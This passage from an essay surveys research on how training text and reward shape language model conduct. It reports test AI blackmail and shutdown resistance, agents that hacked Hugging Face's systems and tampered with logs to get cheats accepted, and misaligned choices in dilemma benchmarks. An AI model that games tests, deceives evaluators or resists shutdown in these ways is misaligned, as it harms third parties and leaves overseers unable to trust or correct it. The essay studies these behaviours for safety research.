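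If reinforcement learning had taught Claude to blackmail people, we would expect misconduct to increase as that training continued, but it decreased. This is fairly good evidence that reward was not the main cause in these tests, though it doesn't rule out any of the causes that come from text.

Hostile-AI fiction is therefore a plausible source of the blackmail, and probably one of several. For a stronger test, researchers could remove it from the pretraining data, keep everything else the same, and see whether the blackmail disappears. They could train a second model with the fiction but without the stories about people who fight for their lives. There is some reason to suspect both kinds of story, based on the training passages that were linked to one model's refusal to be shut down using influence functions.

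In April 2026 Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* reported that models have internal representations of emotions that affect such behaviour. This need not mean that models feel anything. A model that has learned from people what desperation leads to might be influenced by that knowledge when a scenario puts it in a desperate position. If so, Payne's point about missing fear would need some revision, because a model could lack the feeling and still reproduce part of its effect.

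A simpler explanation doesn't involve imitation. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't finish its task once it's switched off. A man who wants to live to see his daughter married reasons the same way, but a system that plans competently could work this out without learning it from human examples.

### When the reward is for passing the test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent several days trying to make the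 scoring program accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. The investigators examined activity involving about 1,200 agents.

These agents attacked Hugging Face to get their answers to pass. The company hadn't wronged or threatened them, and the attack can be explained without human revenge or robot rebellion. Reinforcement learning can explain how a model could come to pursue passing so strongly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model attempts a very hard problem 100 times. In 98 attempts it works honestly and succeeds 2% of the time, and in the other two it cheats and succeeds half the time. It can expect about two honest successes and one dishonest one, so cheating accounts for 2% of its attempts but 34% of its rewards. If training shifts the model's behaviour to match the rewards, it will cheat in 34% of its next attempts, and in 93% after one more round.

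With an easier problem, where honest work succeeds half the time, cheating would stay at 2% throughout. Reward for success should therefore produce misconduct mainly on tasks too hard to do honestly. METR (2026) found a similar pattern when it assessed several developers' agents. On hard tasks, the agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or to appear to have done so. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

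The example also shows why imitation and reward are hard to separate. Reward can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally, so the first two attempts at cheating must have another source. Pretraining is the obvious one, since people have written a great deal about how to break into computers and how to pass exams without studying. Human text may supply the behaviours, and reward may then determine which of them become habits. At least one of the OpenAI agents refused to join in after concluding that another agent's actions were malicious, so the same pressure did not always produce the same conduct.

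Each explanation makes some distinct predictions. If a model is imitating a character, changes such as a new name or a different language should alter its behaviour even when the payoff stays the same. If it is pursuing reward, it should do whatever the scorer accepts. Touchent's results and the renamed AI point towards imitation, while the attack on Hugging Face points towards reward. The Matplotlib case could be either. However, nobody outside OpenAI has shown how training shaped the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and an agent told to pass a test might cheat even if it had never been rewarded for cheating.

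### Apology, repair and mediation

MJ Rathbun apologised to Shambaugh, both in the original discussion and in a separate post, but the attack stayed online. The agent had published the attack itself, so it could presumably have removed it. A man who apologises for putting up a poster that calls his neighbour a thief would normally also take the poster down. The agent produced the verbal part of reconciliation, which is also the easiest part to learn from text, but did not repair the harm.

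Shambaugh behaved better. He told the unknown operator that he wasn't upset, and later withheld some clues to the operator's identity because he didn't want a witch hunt. He wrote his reply to the agent mainly for future AI agents that might read the page, to explain how people expect contributors to behave. His account of the affair has 142 comments, some abusive towards him and others towards the agent. A future model may well train on both his restraint and the abuse.

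People have also made concessions under much greater pressure. In 1962 Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey. Payne warns against reading too much into such cases, since there have been only 80 years of nuclear crises and people study the ones that ended without a nuclear war. But the training data for the models in his study must have included many accounts of this bargain, and the models never made a similar one.

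Models may propose a settlement when a test allows it. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. On arms control, where the original choice was to cooperate or not, models rejected both answers 14 times out of 24, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A war game whose scenario stresses credibility and a closing window of opportunity gives a model playing a leader little reason to propose such terms.

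These experiments hardly cover mediation, although an assistant is more often in the position of a mediator than a combatant. For example, a tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit might ask it for the most vicious letter it can write. A good mediator would first ask what the tenant wants, which is probably the money, and then help write a firm letter that the landlord can answer without losing face. The affinity effect suggests that the conduct of mediators, union representatives and patient older sisters should influence assistants more than that of generals. But the training data may contain few examples of such people, because newspapers seldom report quarrels that someone settles informally.

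## Social norms, and which of them suit an AI system

Shared rules prevent many quarrels. When two strangers reach a door together, for example, one steps back to let the other through. An AI system that learns from human text learns many such rules. Most are as useful to an assistant as to a person, but a few work only because people are separate individuals who need each other.

### What makes a rule a norm

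The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the classic definition of a social norm in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her account, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough people know it and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must expect most others to follow it, and they must believe most others think they should, and may punish them if they don't. A customer at a bakery waits her turn because everyone else is waiting and would object if she didn't. If the others started pushing towards the counter, she would probably push too.

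These conditions separate a norm from a habit, a law and a moral principle. Drinking coffee at eleven every morning is only a habit, because nobody minds if the drinker stops. A law is a rule made by a state, and the norm may differ from it. The limit on British motorways is 70 miles an hour, but many drivers treat 75 as normal and flash their headlights at someone who holds the outside lane at 68. A moral principle doesn't depend on what others do. Someone who thinks it wrong to torture a cat will refuse to do it even in a town where everybody does.

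In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) define a norm by the pattern of approval and disapproval that supports it. They count laws as explicit norms, which are rules that people can put into words. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, have no exact wording, though people agree about when somebody has broken them. A system trained on text can read explicit norms, but it has to infer implicit ones from descriptions of how people react when someone breaks them, such as by stepping back from a person who stands too close.

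### What people do and what they approve of

Descriptive norms are what people in a group usually do, and injunctive norms are what they think people ought to do. Text can misrepresent either.

Suppose that nearly everyone in a town declares all their income and thinks that everyone should. The local newspaper reports on a plumber who hid £80,000, people on a forum argue at length about whether cash from a car boot sale counts, and a comic novel set in the town includes an uncle with two sets of accounts. Nobody posts about filling in a tax return correctly. A model trained on this text could wrongly conclude that half the town cheats, even if it learned the injunctive norm correctly from the newspaper's disapproval of the plumber.

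People state a stricter rule about white lies than the one they enforce, so the stated rule is more misleading than stories are. Proverbs and school rules condemn lying in general, but people in novels and etiquette columns often praise a badly made jumper, and readers think better of them for it. A model that learned only from the stated rule would criticise an aunt's knitting if it thought the work was bad, while one that learned only from the dialogue would flatter everybody.

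An assistant needs to know both kinds of norm and distinguish between them. If a user asks how common tax evasion is, the answer is a descriptive fact. If she asks for help with her own return and the assistant mentions that most people don't declare this sort of income, she will reasonably take that as advice.

### Knowing which rule applies

Leibo and colleagues argue that AI systems need a general competence with norms, because the right behaviour depends on the role and the setting. For example, a writing assistant for a fantasy game may describe violence that would be inappropriate in a kindergarten. They discuss a 2016 puzzle about a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but put a stray phone aside. At the time, researchers expected to have to write such common sense into a reward function, which is very hard. A language model can already identify the phone as something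 that probably belongs to someone, so the model's owner can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. Leibo and colleagues expect its failures to come from losing track of its role.

They also reject the idea of aligning AI with one set of goals. In their view, societies hold together even though their members want different things, because they have ways of preventing and settling conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. Trying to align every system with a single objective could impose one group's values on the rest.

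Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield gave another reason to learn how norms work in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018). They studied "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Suppose an office insists that mugs hang with their handles to the left. A newcomer sees colleagues correct each other about mugs every day, and infers that they would also enforce the rule against eating other people's lunches, which she might see tested only once a year. In their mathematical model, silly rules help a group keep its important rules when members become unsure whether anyone still enforces them. An AI system that ignored the mug rule as unimportant would miss this information and might weaken the lunch rule. The result comes from a model, not from real offices, and it doesn't show that any particular silly rule is worth keeping.

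Skill at following norms is a limited safeguard. Leibo and colleagues accept that norms can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good. In a firm where everyone pads their expenses, an assistant that fits in perfectly will pad them too, and it needs a principle from outside the firm to object. An agent can also know a norm without caring about it, and some situations have no precedent. An agent that finds its employer's love letters while sorting invoices can ask what a discreet secretary would do, but the comparison gives less guidance when the agent reads 40,000 emails in an afternoon, which no secretary has done. AI systems therefore seem to need a few fixed rules as well.

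### Moral distinctions in base models

Pretraining seems to supply at least part of this competence. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They examined seven base models and the post-trained version of each. For each concern, they wrote or collected about 200 short scenarios and found the direction inside the model that separated those scenarios from the others. A control set described breaches of mere convention. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern.

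All five concerns were detectable in all seven base models. Authority was the easiest to detect and loyalty the hardest. But the threshold for detection was low. In the weakest cases, a relevant post may have scored higher than a comparison text only slightly more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Post-training changed these distinctions differently in each model family. It strengthened care in the smaller Llama model and sanctity in Mistral, but weakened all five concerns in the smallest Qwen model. It also made the Llama models more consistent. Before post-training, a third of the layers (successive processing steps) in the smaller Llama model ranked moral posts below conventional ones on the scale meant to identify moral posts, but only 4% did afterwards. Steering a model along a concern's direction shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire proportionally in 68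 of 70 cases, so the models use these directions.

The results best support the claim that a base model can tell cruelty from bad manners before anyone has taught it to be an assistant. The researchers also take the results as support for the view that morality consists of several distinct concerns and not just harm, but this goes too far because they chose the five categories themselves, and a different list might have produced directions that separated just as well. The results provide little evidence about conduct, since the only behaviour tested was answering questionnaires.

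### Learning a norm from onions

Children pick up many norms by watching. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used a cooking game to test whether a machine could do the same. They recruited 300 adults in the United States; 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier studies had found that Latino Americans were more group-oriented on average, so the researchers expected them to share more.

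Each player ran one side of a kitchen for 60 seconds and earned 10 points for every onion soup delivered. A computer program ran the other side, though players took it for a person. Its chef had to walk much further for onions and kept asking for help. Players could leave onions on a bridge between the two sides, but lost time by doing so. In the first round, Latino players shared 0.24 onions per soup and White players shared 0.14.

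The researchers then applied inverse reinforcement learning to 2,958 recorded trips with an onion, including 476 in which the player gave it away. If having the onion oneself was worth 1, the other chef's having it was worth 0.27 in the rewards learned from Latino players and 0.08 in those learned from White players. In six new kitchen layouts, the rewards learned from Latino players always favoured sharing more. The researchers also used the two values in a different task, where an agent with a good income could give money to a poorer one. The agent with the Latino players' rewards donated more often.

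This is a good demonstration that a system can infer how much people value helping and apply it in a new setting, but much weaker evidence about the two cultures. The gap of 0.10 onions is less than half the typical spread within either group, so an agent that assumed each person was like their group's average would often be wrong. Women made up 78% of the White players but 52% of the Latino ones, and the researchers note that gender may also have influenced sharing. Helping did not reduce anyone's pay. The researchers chose the features by hand and told the system that onions corresponded to money, although making that link is arguably the hardest part of the generalisation. They didn't check whether the players would have donated as the agents did.

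The agents learned a descriptive norm, because the data recorded what people did rather than what they thought was right. Players who received onions from the other chef in the second round shared significantly more in the third, while those who received none behaved as before. A system that watches a group may therefore be measuring how its members have recently treated each other. Oliveira and colleagues warn that it could also learn a group's prejudices, and suggest filters to prevent this. The filters would need a standard that didn't come from watching the group.

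### Whose norms fill the text

Language models learn from whoever wrote the most, not from one chosen community. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues found that the models of the time answered psychological tests most like people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that the resemblance fell steeply for cultures less like that of the United States. The "human" values attributed to a model may therefore be those of a minority of humans. Assistants might exaggerate this bias if they adopt traits more readily from characters linked to elite universities.

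More recent work suggests that training in more languages hasn't solved the problem. Yu and colleagues cite studies from 2025 as evidence that the skew may persist in multilingual models. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding that leading models are far more uniform in their values than human populations are.

Post-training can add to the uniformity. In the standard mathematical account of reinforcement learning from human preferences, the trained model's probability of an answer y to a prompt x is

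π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)),

where π₀ is the model before this training, r is the reward and β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose a woman asks how to tell her uncles the date of her wedding, when they expect her to consult them first. The starting model is equally likely to suggest that she consult them or that she simply announce it. Raters slightly prefer the announcement, so it earns 0.1 more reward. With β = 10, the model will recommend it 73% of the time, and with β = 50, more than 99%. A slight majority among the raters has become near unanimity in the assistant.

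The assistant could still serve her well if it changed its advice once she explained what her family expects. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested this ability by training three models to favour one side in everyday dilemmas that involve six cultural contrasts, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family when the training had covered neither. With more training, they also stopped following instructions to answer from the other side, and mostly could no longer tell which answer that side would give.

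Briefly training one model to match its answers to viewpoints restored both abilities from near zero to over 90% and left its default largely unchanged. The loss is therefore avoidable, at least in the laboratory. The experiment also shows that the norm an assistant follows by default and the norms it can follow on request need separate tests. How far current assistants have lost this flexibility remains unclear from this experiment, because it deliberately trained on one side only, whereas commercial post-training combines many aims.

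### Where a good person is a poor guide

Even if the text represented everyone fairly, an assistant might still go wrong by behaving as a good person would. Developers rely on this comparison. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* compares the company's models to a "high-integrity human assistant", and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, refers to what a conscientious professional would do in Claude's position. But an assistant's position differs from a person's. One model runs as many copies that tend to make the same mistakes. It serves people whose interests conflict, sometimes in the same dispute. It also doesn't need friends, wages or a good reputation, and those needs restrain most people's behaviour.

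Loyalty to colleagues is a virtue in people, within limits. A nurse who quietly finishes a tired colleague's paperwork is kind and helps the ward run better. An AI agent that approves another agent's unfinished safety check does worse, because the two may be copies with the same blind spot, which the check was there to catch. Loyalty to a client causes a different problem. A solicitor who acts for a tenant will refuse to act for the landlord, but an assistant may advise both on the same evening. It can't take either side as a solicitor does, but it can help each of them honestly without revealing what the other has told it.

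People admire whistleblowers, and a model trained on accounts of them might imitate them. Suppose an assistant looks through 10 million sets of business records, of which 1,000 contain serious fraud. It detects 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags one honest firm in a thousand. If it reported every firm it flagged to the police, it would report 900 guilty firms and about 10,000 innocent ones. An accountant with the same error rate who sees 50 sets of records a year would wrongly accuse somebody about once in 20 years. She could also visit the firm and ask questions, and since she might lose her job, she would want to be sure before reporting it.

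Large crimes have usually needed many people to keep quiet, and criminals could rely on an assistant that never tells anyone. This is a serious argument against having an assistant always stay silent, but it has options short of going to the police. It can refuse to take part, tell the user why, and, if it has permission, raise the matter with someone in the organisation.

The ambition to do a job very well transfers to an AI assistant without much trouble. Wanting a bigger job is useful in people because rivals, the need for others' support and eventual retirement keep that ambition in check. An AI agent might sincerely want to do more good and give itself more accounts and computing power for that purpose, but it would face fewer of these checks.

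White lies are the clearest case of decent human conduct that an assistant should probably not copy. An aunt who gives someone a jumper knows that people praise gifts out of politeness, so she discounts the praise, and she has other ways of finding out whether they like it. A man who asks an assistant whether his novel is ready for publishers wants information. If the assistant encourages every novelist, none of them can learn anything from its encouragement, which harms those with good books as much as those with bad ones. The assistant can still be tactful by starting with the chapter that works.

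### Two written standards

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) both set out how the companies want their models to behave. The *Model Spec* combines fixed rules with defaults that users or the businesses building on the model can change. Under its chain of command, OpenAI's instructions take priority over the business's, which take priority over the user's. Among the risks it addresses is a model pursuing the wrong goal, such as an assistant that deletes every file when a user asks it to clean up the desktop. Anthropic's constitution has a few absolute prohibitions but otherwise relies more on explained reasons and the model's judgement. The constitution resembles the competence that Leibo and colleagues want, while the *Model Spec* is closer to a body of explicit norms, though each contains some of both.

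Anthropic and OpenAI reach similar conclusions on the hard cases. Anthropic tells Claude not to tell even white lies, and OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users. On whistleblowing, Anthropic asks Claude for now to rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, because Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough and society has no arrangements for such reports. OpenAI's 2025 text lists whistleblowing among the goals a model must not adopt on its own. Better judgement in models would weaken Anthropic's reason but not OpenAI's.

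Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict their models' ambitions. Anthropic tells Claude not to seek power without authorisation and, if its values conflict, generally to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical views. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as a goal for the company, not one for its models to pursue on their own initiative. The main changes in the August 2026 revision of the Model Spec, as listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, concern teenagers, false premises and the description of a model's abilities, and do not affect these points.

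The agreement may reflect something real about an AI system's position. It also suits the companies, because few businesses would buy an assistant that might report them. Neither document is evidence of how the models behave.

### Flourishing as a goal

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think rules against harm are not enough. They call for "positive alignment", which means AI that stays safe and cooperative and also actively supports human flourishing, in ways users choose for themselves. A system can obey every prohibition and still give shallow advice. Training on people's preferences doesn't fix this, because people may prefer flattery to the truth. The prohibitions also contain value judgements that few people notice. A model will refuse to help build a bomb but may help make a factory farm more efficient, although many people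 object to both.

This argument is persuasive about white lies, since no list of forbidden sentences would produce a good reader for the novelist. It is less persuasive about ambition, because a system with its own idea of human flourishing has a reason to be ambitious and might press that idea on people who disagree. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise the danger of paternalism and answer that users must set the goals, as a patient keeps the final say when she consults a doctor. They also suggest that aiming at something good could lead models away from faults such as flattery, but they have not tested this.

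An assistant that lets users set the goals still has to make choices. Suppose a student tells it in September never to give her a solution until she has tried the problem. One night in January, with an essay due the next morning, she demands the answer to a problem she hasn't tried. Her earlier instruction is what she wants on reflection, but she is an adult and may have changed her mind. A good tutor would probably remind her of that instruction and, if she insisted, give her the answer.

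## Changing what the model reads

A developer who wants an assistant to behave like that tutor can reward good replies or, earlier in training, change the text the model learns from. The obvious changes are to remove bad examples and to add good ones. Many developers already filter abusive pages out of pretraining data because they reasonably assume that a model can't copy what it has never read. However, this filtering also keeps the model from learning to recognise abuse, and experiments so far suggest that adding text usually has more effect than removing it.

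### Four models and 4,174 dilemmas

Tice and colleagues trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. The training text differed only in what it contained about AI. One model read ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove nearly everything about AI, which was 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to replace it. The remaining two read the ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The AI systems choose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

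The test has 4,174 situations with two possible actions each. In one, an AI that is designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. For 2,671 of the situations, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about similar cases, so the last two models had trained on text that more or less contained the answers. The researchers generated no documents for the other 1,503, to test whether the effect would extend to situations the training text didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The researchers instructed the post-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

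| Text about AI | Base model, matching documents | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, matching documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Nearly all removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Bad examples added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Good examples added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |

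Removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 percentage points, while adding good examples lowered it by 36. Doing both lowered the base model's rate to 4%, but after post-training the rate was 7%, only slightly below the 9% from adding good examples alone.

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% and 51% in the first column are both close to chance. They are weak evidence that bad examples taught the model to misbehave, especially as the held-out rate didn't change. The late additions are much stronger evidence, because 67% is well above chance, and another variant that read bad examples at the very end of training reached 74%.

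The comparison is somewhat unfair to filtering. The blocklist removed good and neutral text about AI along with the bad, including anything that mentioned OpenAI or large language models. One discarded podcast transcript mostly advertises a free course on professional networking, though a guest also predicts endless war between humans and any equally intelligent species. The filtered model therefore learned little about how an AI system might behave in a dilemma. The good examples, by contrast, often described an AI system considering the bad action and explaining its reasons for rejecting it.

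The successful documents also resembled the test. When the researchers tried fiction instead, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the improvement was much smaller. This may be because most of a novel is plot and scenery. The successful documents may also have done better because they covered the same safety topics as the questions, in which case the 9% partly measures familiarity with the subject. The effect looks narrow, since the good examples barely changed the models' scores on a general personality test and did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers finetuned the models on bad medical or financial advice.

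### Timing, cost and an odd result

The benefit remained after post-training, which used the same data for every model. On the held-out questions, the final rate was 7% for the model with good examples throughout and 31% for the unfiltered one. Another 730 million tokens of training on Python and multiple-choice questions didn't remove the difference.

Adding good examples only during midtraining, roughly the last tenth of base-model training, required about a tenth as many documents as adding them throughout. It worked better than adding them throughout before post-training, but worse afterwards (14% against 9%). A developer could therefore get most of the benefit with an existing base model. But Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so a difference of a few points between schedules may be due to chance.

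The average score on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the researchers added good examples throughout, and to 47% when they added them late. Adding bad examples throughout lowered it to 46%, which suggests that the drop came from adding many extra documents and had little to do with whether the AI systems in them behaved well.

Surprisingly, the model that had read bad examples throughout (third row of the table) was the worst of the original four before post-training, but afterwards it chose badly only 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read no added examples. Bad examples added only in midtraining had no such benefit. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model's rate had already dropped substantially early in midtraining,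 while it was still reading the same proportion of bad examples. The researchers found no obvious mistake in their set-up.

### What 4chan taught a small model

The suggestion about early exposure comes from an experiment on human-written text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus a varying share, from 0 to 25%, of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. Base models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text themselves, but they were also better at detecting toxicity, and the researchers could reduce their toxicity further by steering their internal activity, at least up to a certain share of 4chan text.

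Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts than it has separate internal directions, so some concepts must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept,

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, for all j other than i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. Imagine that the direction for abuse overlaps by 0.8 with the direction for medical frankness. Steering the model one unit away from abuse also removes 0.8 units of frankness, so it stops insulting patients but won't name their disease either. If the overlap were 0.2, a developer could steer much harder before doing the same damage. In a very small model built to test this idea, entanglement fell as the rare kind of data became more common.

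In the larger models, internal detection improved by an average of only about one percentage point. Toxic wording is also simpler than conduct such as holding a grudge, and developers do not usually post-train assistants by steering. The experiment still matters here because it varied human behaviour, if only a crude kind. It suggests that a base model can learn what abuse is from text that also makes it more abusive, and that later training can use that knowledge.

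### Example or salience

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same kind of documents on a model about the size of its earlier reasoning model o4-mini. After pretraining, one copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

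On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models came out in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller and all three behaved much better than the earlier models had. On the seven tests in conversation, however, the two models that had read documents always did at least as well as the third, and on five of the tests it made little difference which documents they had read. On the other two, the good documents led to better behaviour in a blackmail scenario, while the bad documents led to better results on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being.

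Little carried over to tasks in which the model acted as an agent. Some of these tempted it to break rules secretly, and others were programming problems that it could pass only by cheating. The copy with good documents did best on tests for collusion with other agents and falsified logs, but worst on a test of checking long documents. On average, the three copies did not differ significantly.

If documents work by setting an example, good and bad ones should have opposite effects. OpenAI proposes instead that the documents mainly help the model recognise situations involving deception or sabotage. Both kinds of document would do this, and reinforcement learning could then teach the desired behaviour from fewer attempts. The conversation tests mostly favour OpenAI's explanation, while the multiple-choice questions favour the idea that documents set an example.

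Salience alone doesn't explain why the model should behave better after noticing that it could deceive someone, since noticing the opportunity could also make deception more likely. The bad documents themselves may partly explain the improvement. One is a news feature about an AI monitor that keeps quiet about a security flaw, and it discusses what this implies for the design of safer systems. The feature conveys both a descriptive norm, that AI systems hide things, and an injunctive one, that they shouldn't. A multiple-choice question much like the article might bring out the descriptive norm, whereas an open conversation might bring out the injunctive one. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could do so by rewriting the documents to present the same misconduct with approval, with disapproval and without comment.

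OpenAI also raises the possibility that the documents made the models better at recognising safety tests, which would improve their scores much as a better character would.

Both effects probably exist. Salience fits the 4chan results and could help explain the odd result, but it can't explain why bad examples added late left a model worse after post-training. OpenAI used only one type of document and added it only late, so the weak results on agent tasks don't rule out that better text or earlier training would work better. The weak results are consistent with other signs that the effects are fragile. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of midtraining reversed when just 2% of later finetuning examples conflicted with it.

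### Comments on ordinary documents

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a method that keeps the bad examples in the training data and adds comments. The researchers wrote a constitution, a list of values for the assistant, and had another language model write short reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents as an assistant with those values. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless. The reflections average 53 tokens, follow a marker that identifies the assistant as the speaker, and add only 0.55% to the training text. For instance, a reflection might interrupt a forum post on how to invent damage and keep a tenant's deposit to explain why this is dishonest and who loses by it.

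The main experiment used five models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. One model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, one only in midtraining, and one at both stages. The other two were comparison models without reflections. One learned from all the documents, and the other from all but the harmful ones, which made up 5.5% of the tokens. All five had the same post-training.

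One test used moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. In one of them, an AI discovers that researchers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report the fraud or take the risky option of hiding it so that patients can keep taking the drug. Two models had read reflections throughout pretraining, and one of these also read them in midtraining. Both chose the risky option in the dilemmas much less often than the other three models. The one without the midtraining repeat chose it 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model and 19 points less often than the model that read reflections only in midtraining. Filtering out the harmful documents brought no such improvement. The early reflections also changed which values the models put first, from learning and creativity to truthfulness and justice.

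Reflections in midtraining were enough for a model to resist users who try to trick it into helping with something harmful. This may partly reconcile the results with those of Tice and colleagues, whose late additions worked well on questions close to the added documents. Learning to refuse a recognisable kind of request may need only examples seen late in training, while weighing two values in an unfamiliar case may need practice across many subjects. The studies also differ in their text and tests, so timing may not explain the difference in results.

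In a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, early reflections had an advantage of only about 4 points over late ones on the dilemmas. The advantage may therefore grow with scale, but two sizes are weak evidence of what would happen in a commercial model. Most of the gain on the dilemmas disappeared when the researchers post-trained the models on ordinary answers instead of answers in the same voice as the reflections. They scored the dilemmas by the probability the models gave each option, because small models often hedge when they have to write an answer.

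With the smaller models, the researchers could also vary the reflections. Reflections written in the third person did little to help the model follow the constitution. Reflections attached to harmful documents also helped little when the model wasn't trained to predict the documents themselves. The model apparently had to learn both the bad example and the assistant's own response to it.

### From text about AI to text about people

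Most of this evidence concerns text about AI systems. Tice and colleagues kept the text about people nearly the same for all four models, and OpenAI also used documents about AI. The reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comment on much human behaviour, but they are written in the assistant's voice. None of these studies shows what would happen if a model read more about loyal friends or less about feuding families.

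The filtered model from Tice and colleagues was trained on very little text about AI, so when it was told that it was an AI, it had to rely mostly on what it had learned about people. It made fewer bad choices than the unfiltered model, so we can infer that human conduct in general was a better guide on these questions than the usual writing about AI. The result doesn't show which conduct helped, and the filtered model's answers on the personality test were close to chance, which suggests that it often had little basis for choosing.

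*Story Imprinting* found that finetuning on stories about people can also change an assistant. In its preliminary trials, stories with AI characters had no clear advantage over those with human ones. If the same holds in pretraining, adding examples of good human behaviour might work about as well as adding examples of good AI behaviour, particularly if the characters resemble the assistant. Documents about users can also change what a model believes about them, so good examples that present everyone as honest could make the model gullible.

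Human misconduct would be much harder to filter out than text about AI. A blocklist can find most articles that mention robots, but almost every novel and newspaper contains lies, grudges or broken promises. A filter strict enough to remove them would also discard *Hamlet* and most advice columns. On present evidence, the better plan is to keep the misconduct in a story and add a character who notices it and says so, such as an accountant who spots a forgery.

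Researchers could test this by repeating the four conditions with text about human conduct: ordinary text, text with the worst betrayals removed, text with added stories of colleagues who cheat each other, and text with added stories of colleagues who keep awkward promises. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train, so four would cost around $140,000, plus the writing of the stories.

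### Asserting and describing

Anyone who adds good examples has to decide how to write them. *Assert, don't describe* tested ten features of style using pairs of short passages about animals. The passages in each pair had the same topic and differed in one feature. In one pair, about an animal stuck in a ventilation shaft, one passage refers to a "moral duty" to free it and the other to a "protocol". The researchers finetuned small base models on either 100 passages with a feature or 100 without it, then measured which of two answers each model assigned higher probability to in 50 cases. Both answers used nearly the same words about animals, but only one favoured their welfare.

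The score is the average log-probability per token of the pro-welfare answer minus that of the other answer. In Llama 3.2 1B, passages that expressed certainty raised the score by 0.192 compared with tentative ones. Moral vocabulary raised it by 0.174, which multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by about 1.19 per token. Emotional words, evaluative claims and narrative structure had nearly as much effect. Hedged language lowered the score by 0.142 and concrete sensory detail lowered it by 0.064, while writing in the first person made no significant difference. Nine of the ten effects had the same direction in the larger Mistral 7B, though several were much weaker.

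The researchers conclude that writers who want to influence a model should assert a position instead of only describing a scene. But both models already preferred the pro-welfare answer in 48 of the 50 cases before any finetuning, and finetuning lowered the score of most Llama models. Emotional passages reduced it from 0.774 to 0.656, and unemotional ones to 0.485. In such cases, the recommended style weakened the model's existing view less than the alternative did. Moral vocabulary was one of the few features that raised the score above its starting point.

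The advice also applies to opinions, which are not the same as conduct. The helpers in *Story Imprinting* never said they liked spreadsheets, but the assistant still adopted the preference. A scene may therefore be enough to pass on a habit when the character resembles the assistant, while a view about cruelty to animals may need someone to state it. It would be sensible for training stories about honesty to include both the honest act and a character's reason for it. Stating every view with total certainty would be risky, because the model might learn the certainty too, and people with bad causes can use the same technique.

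### Traits that filters miss

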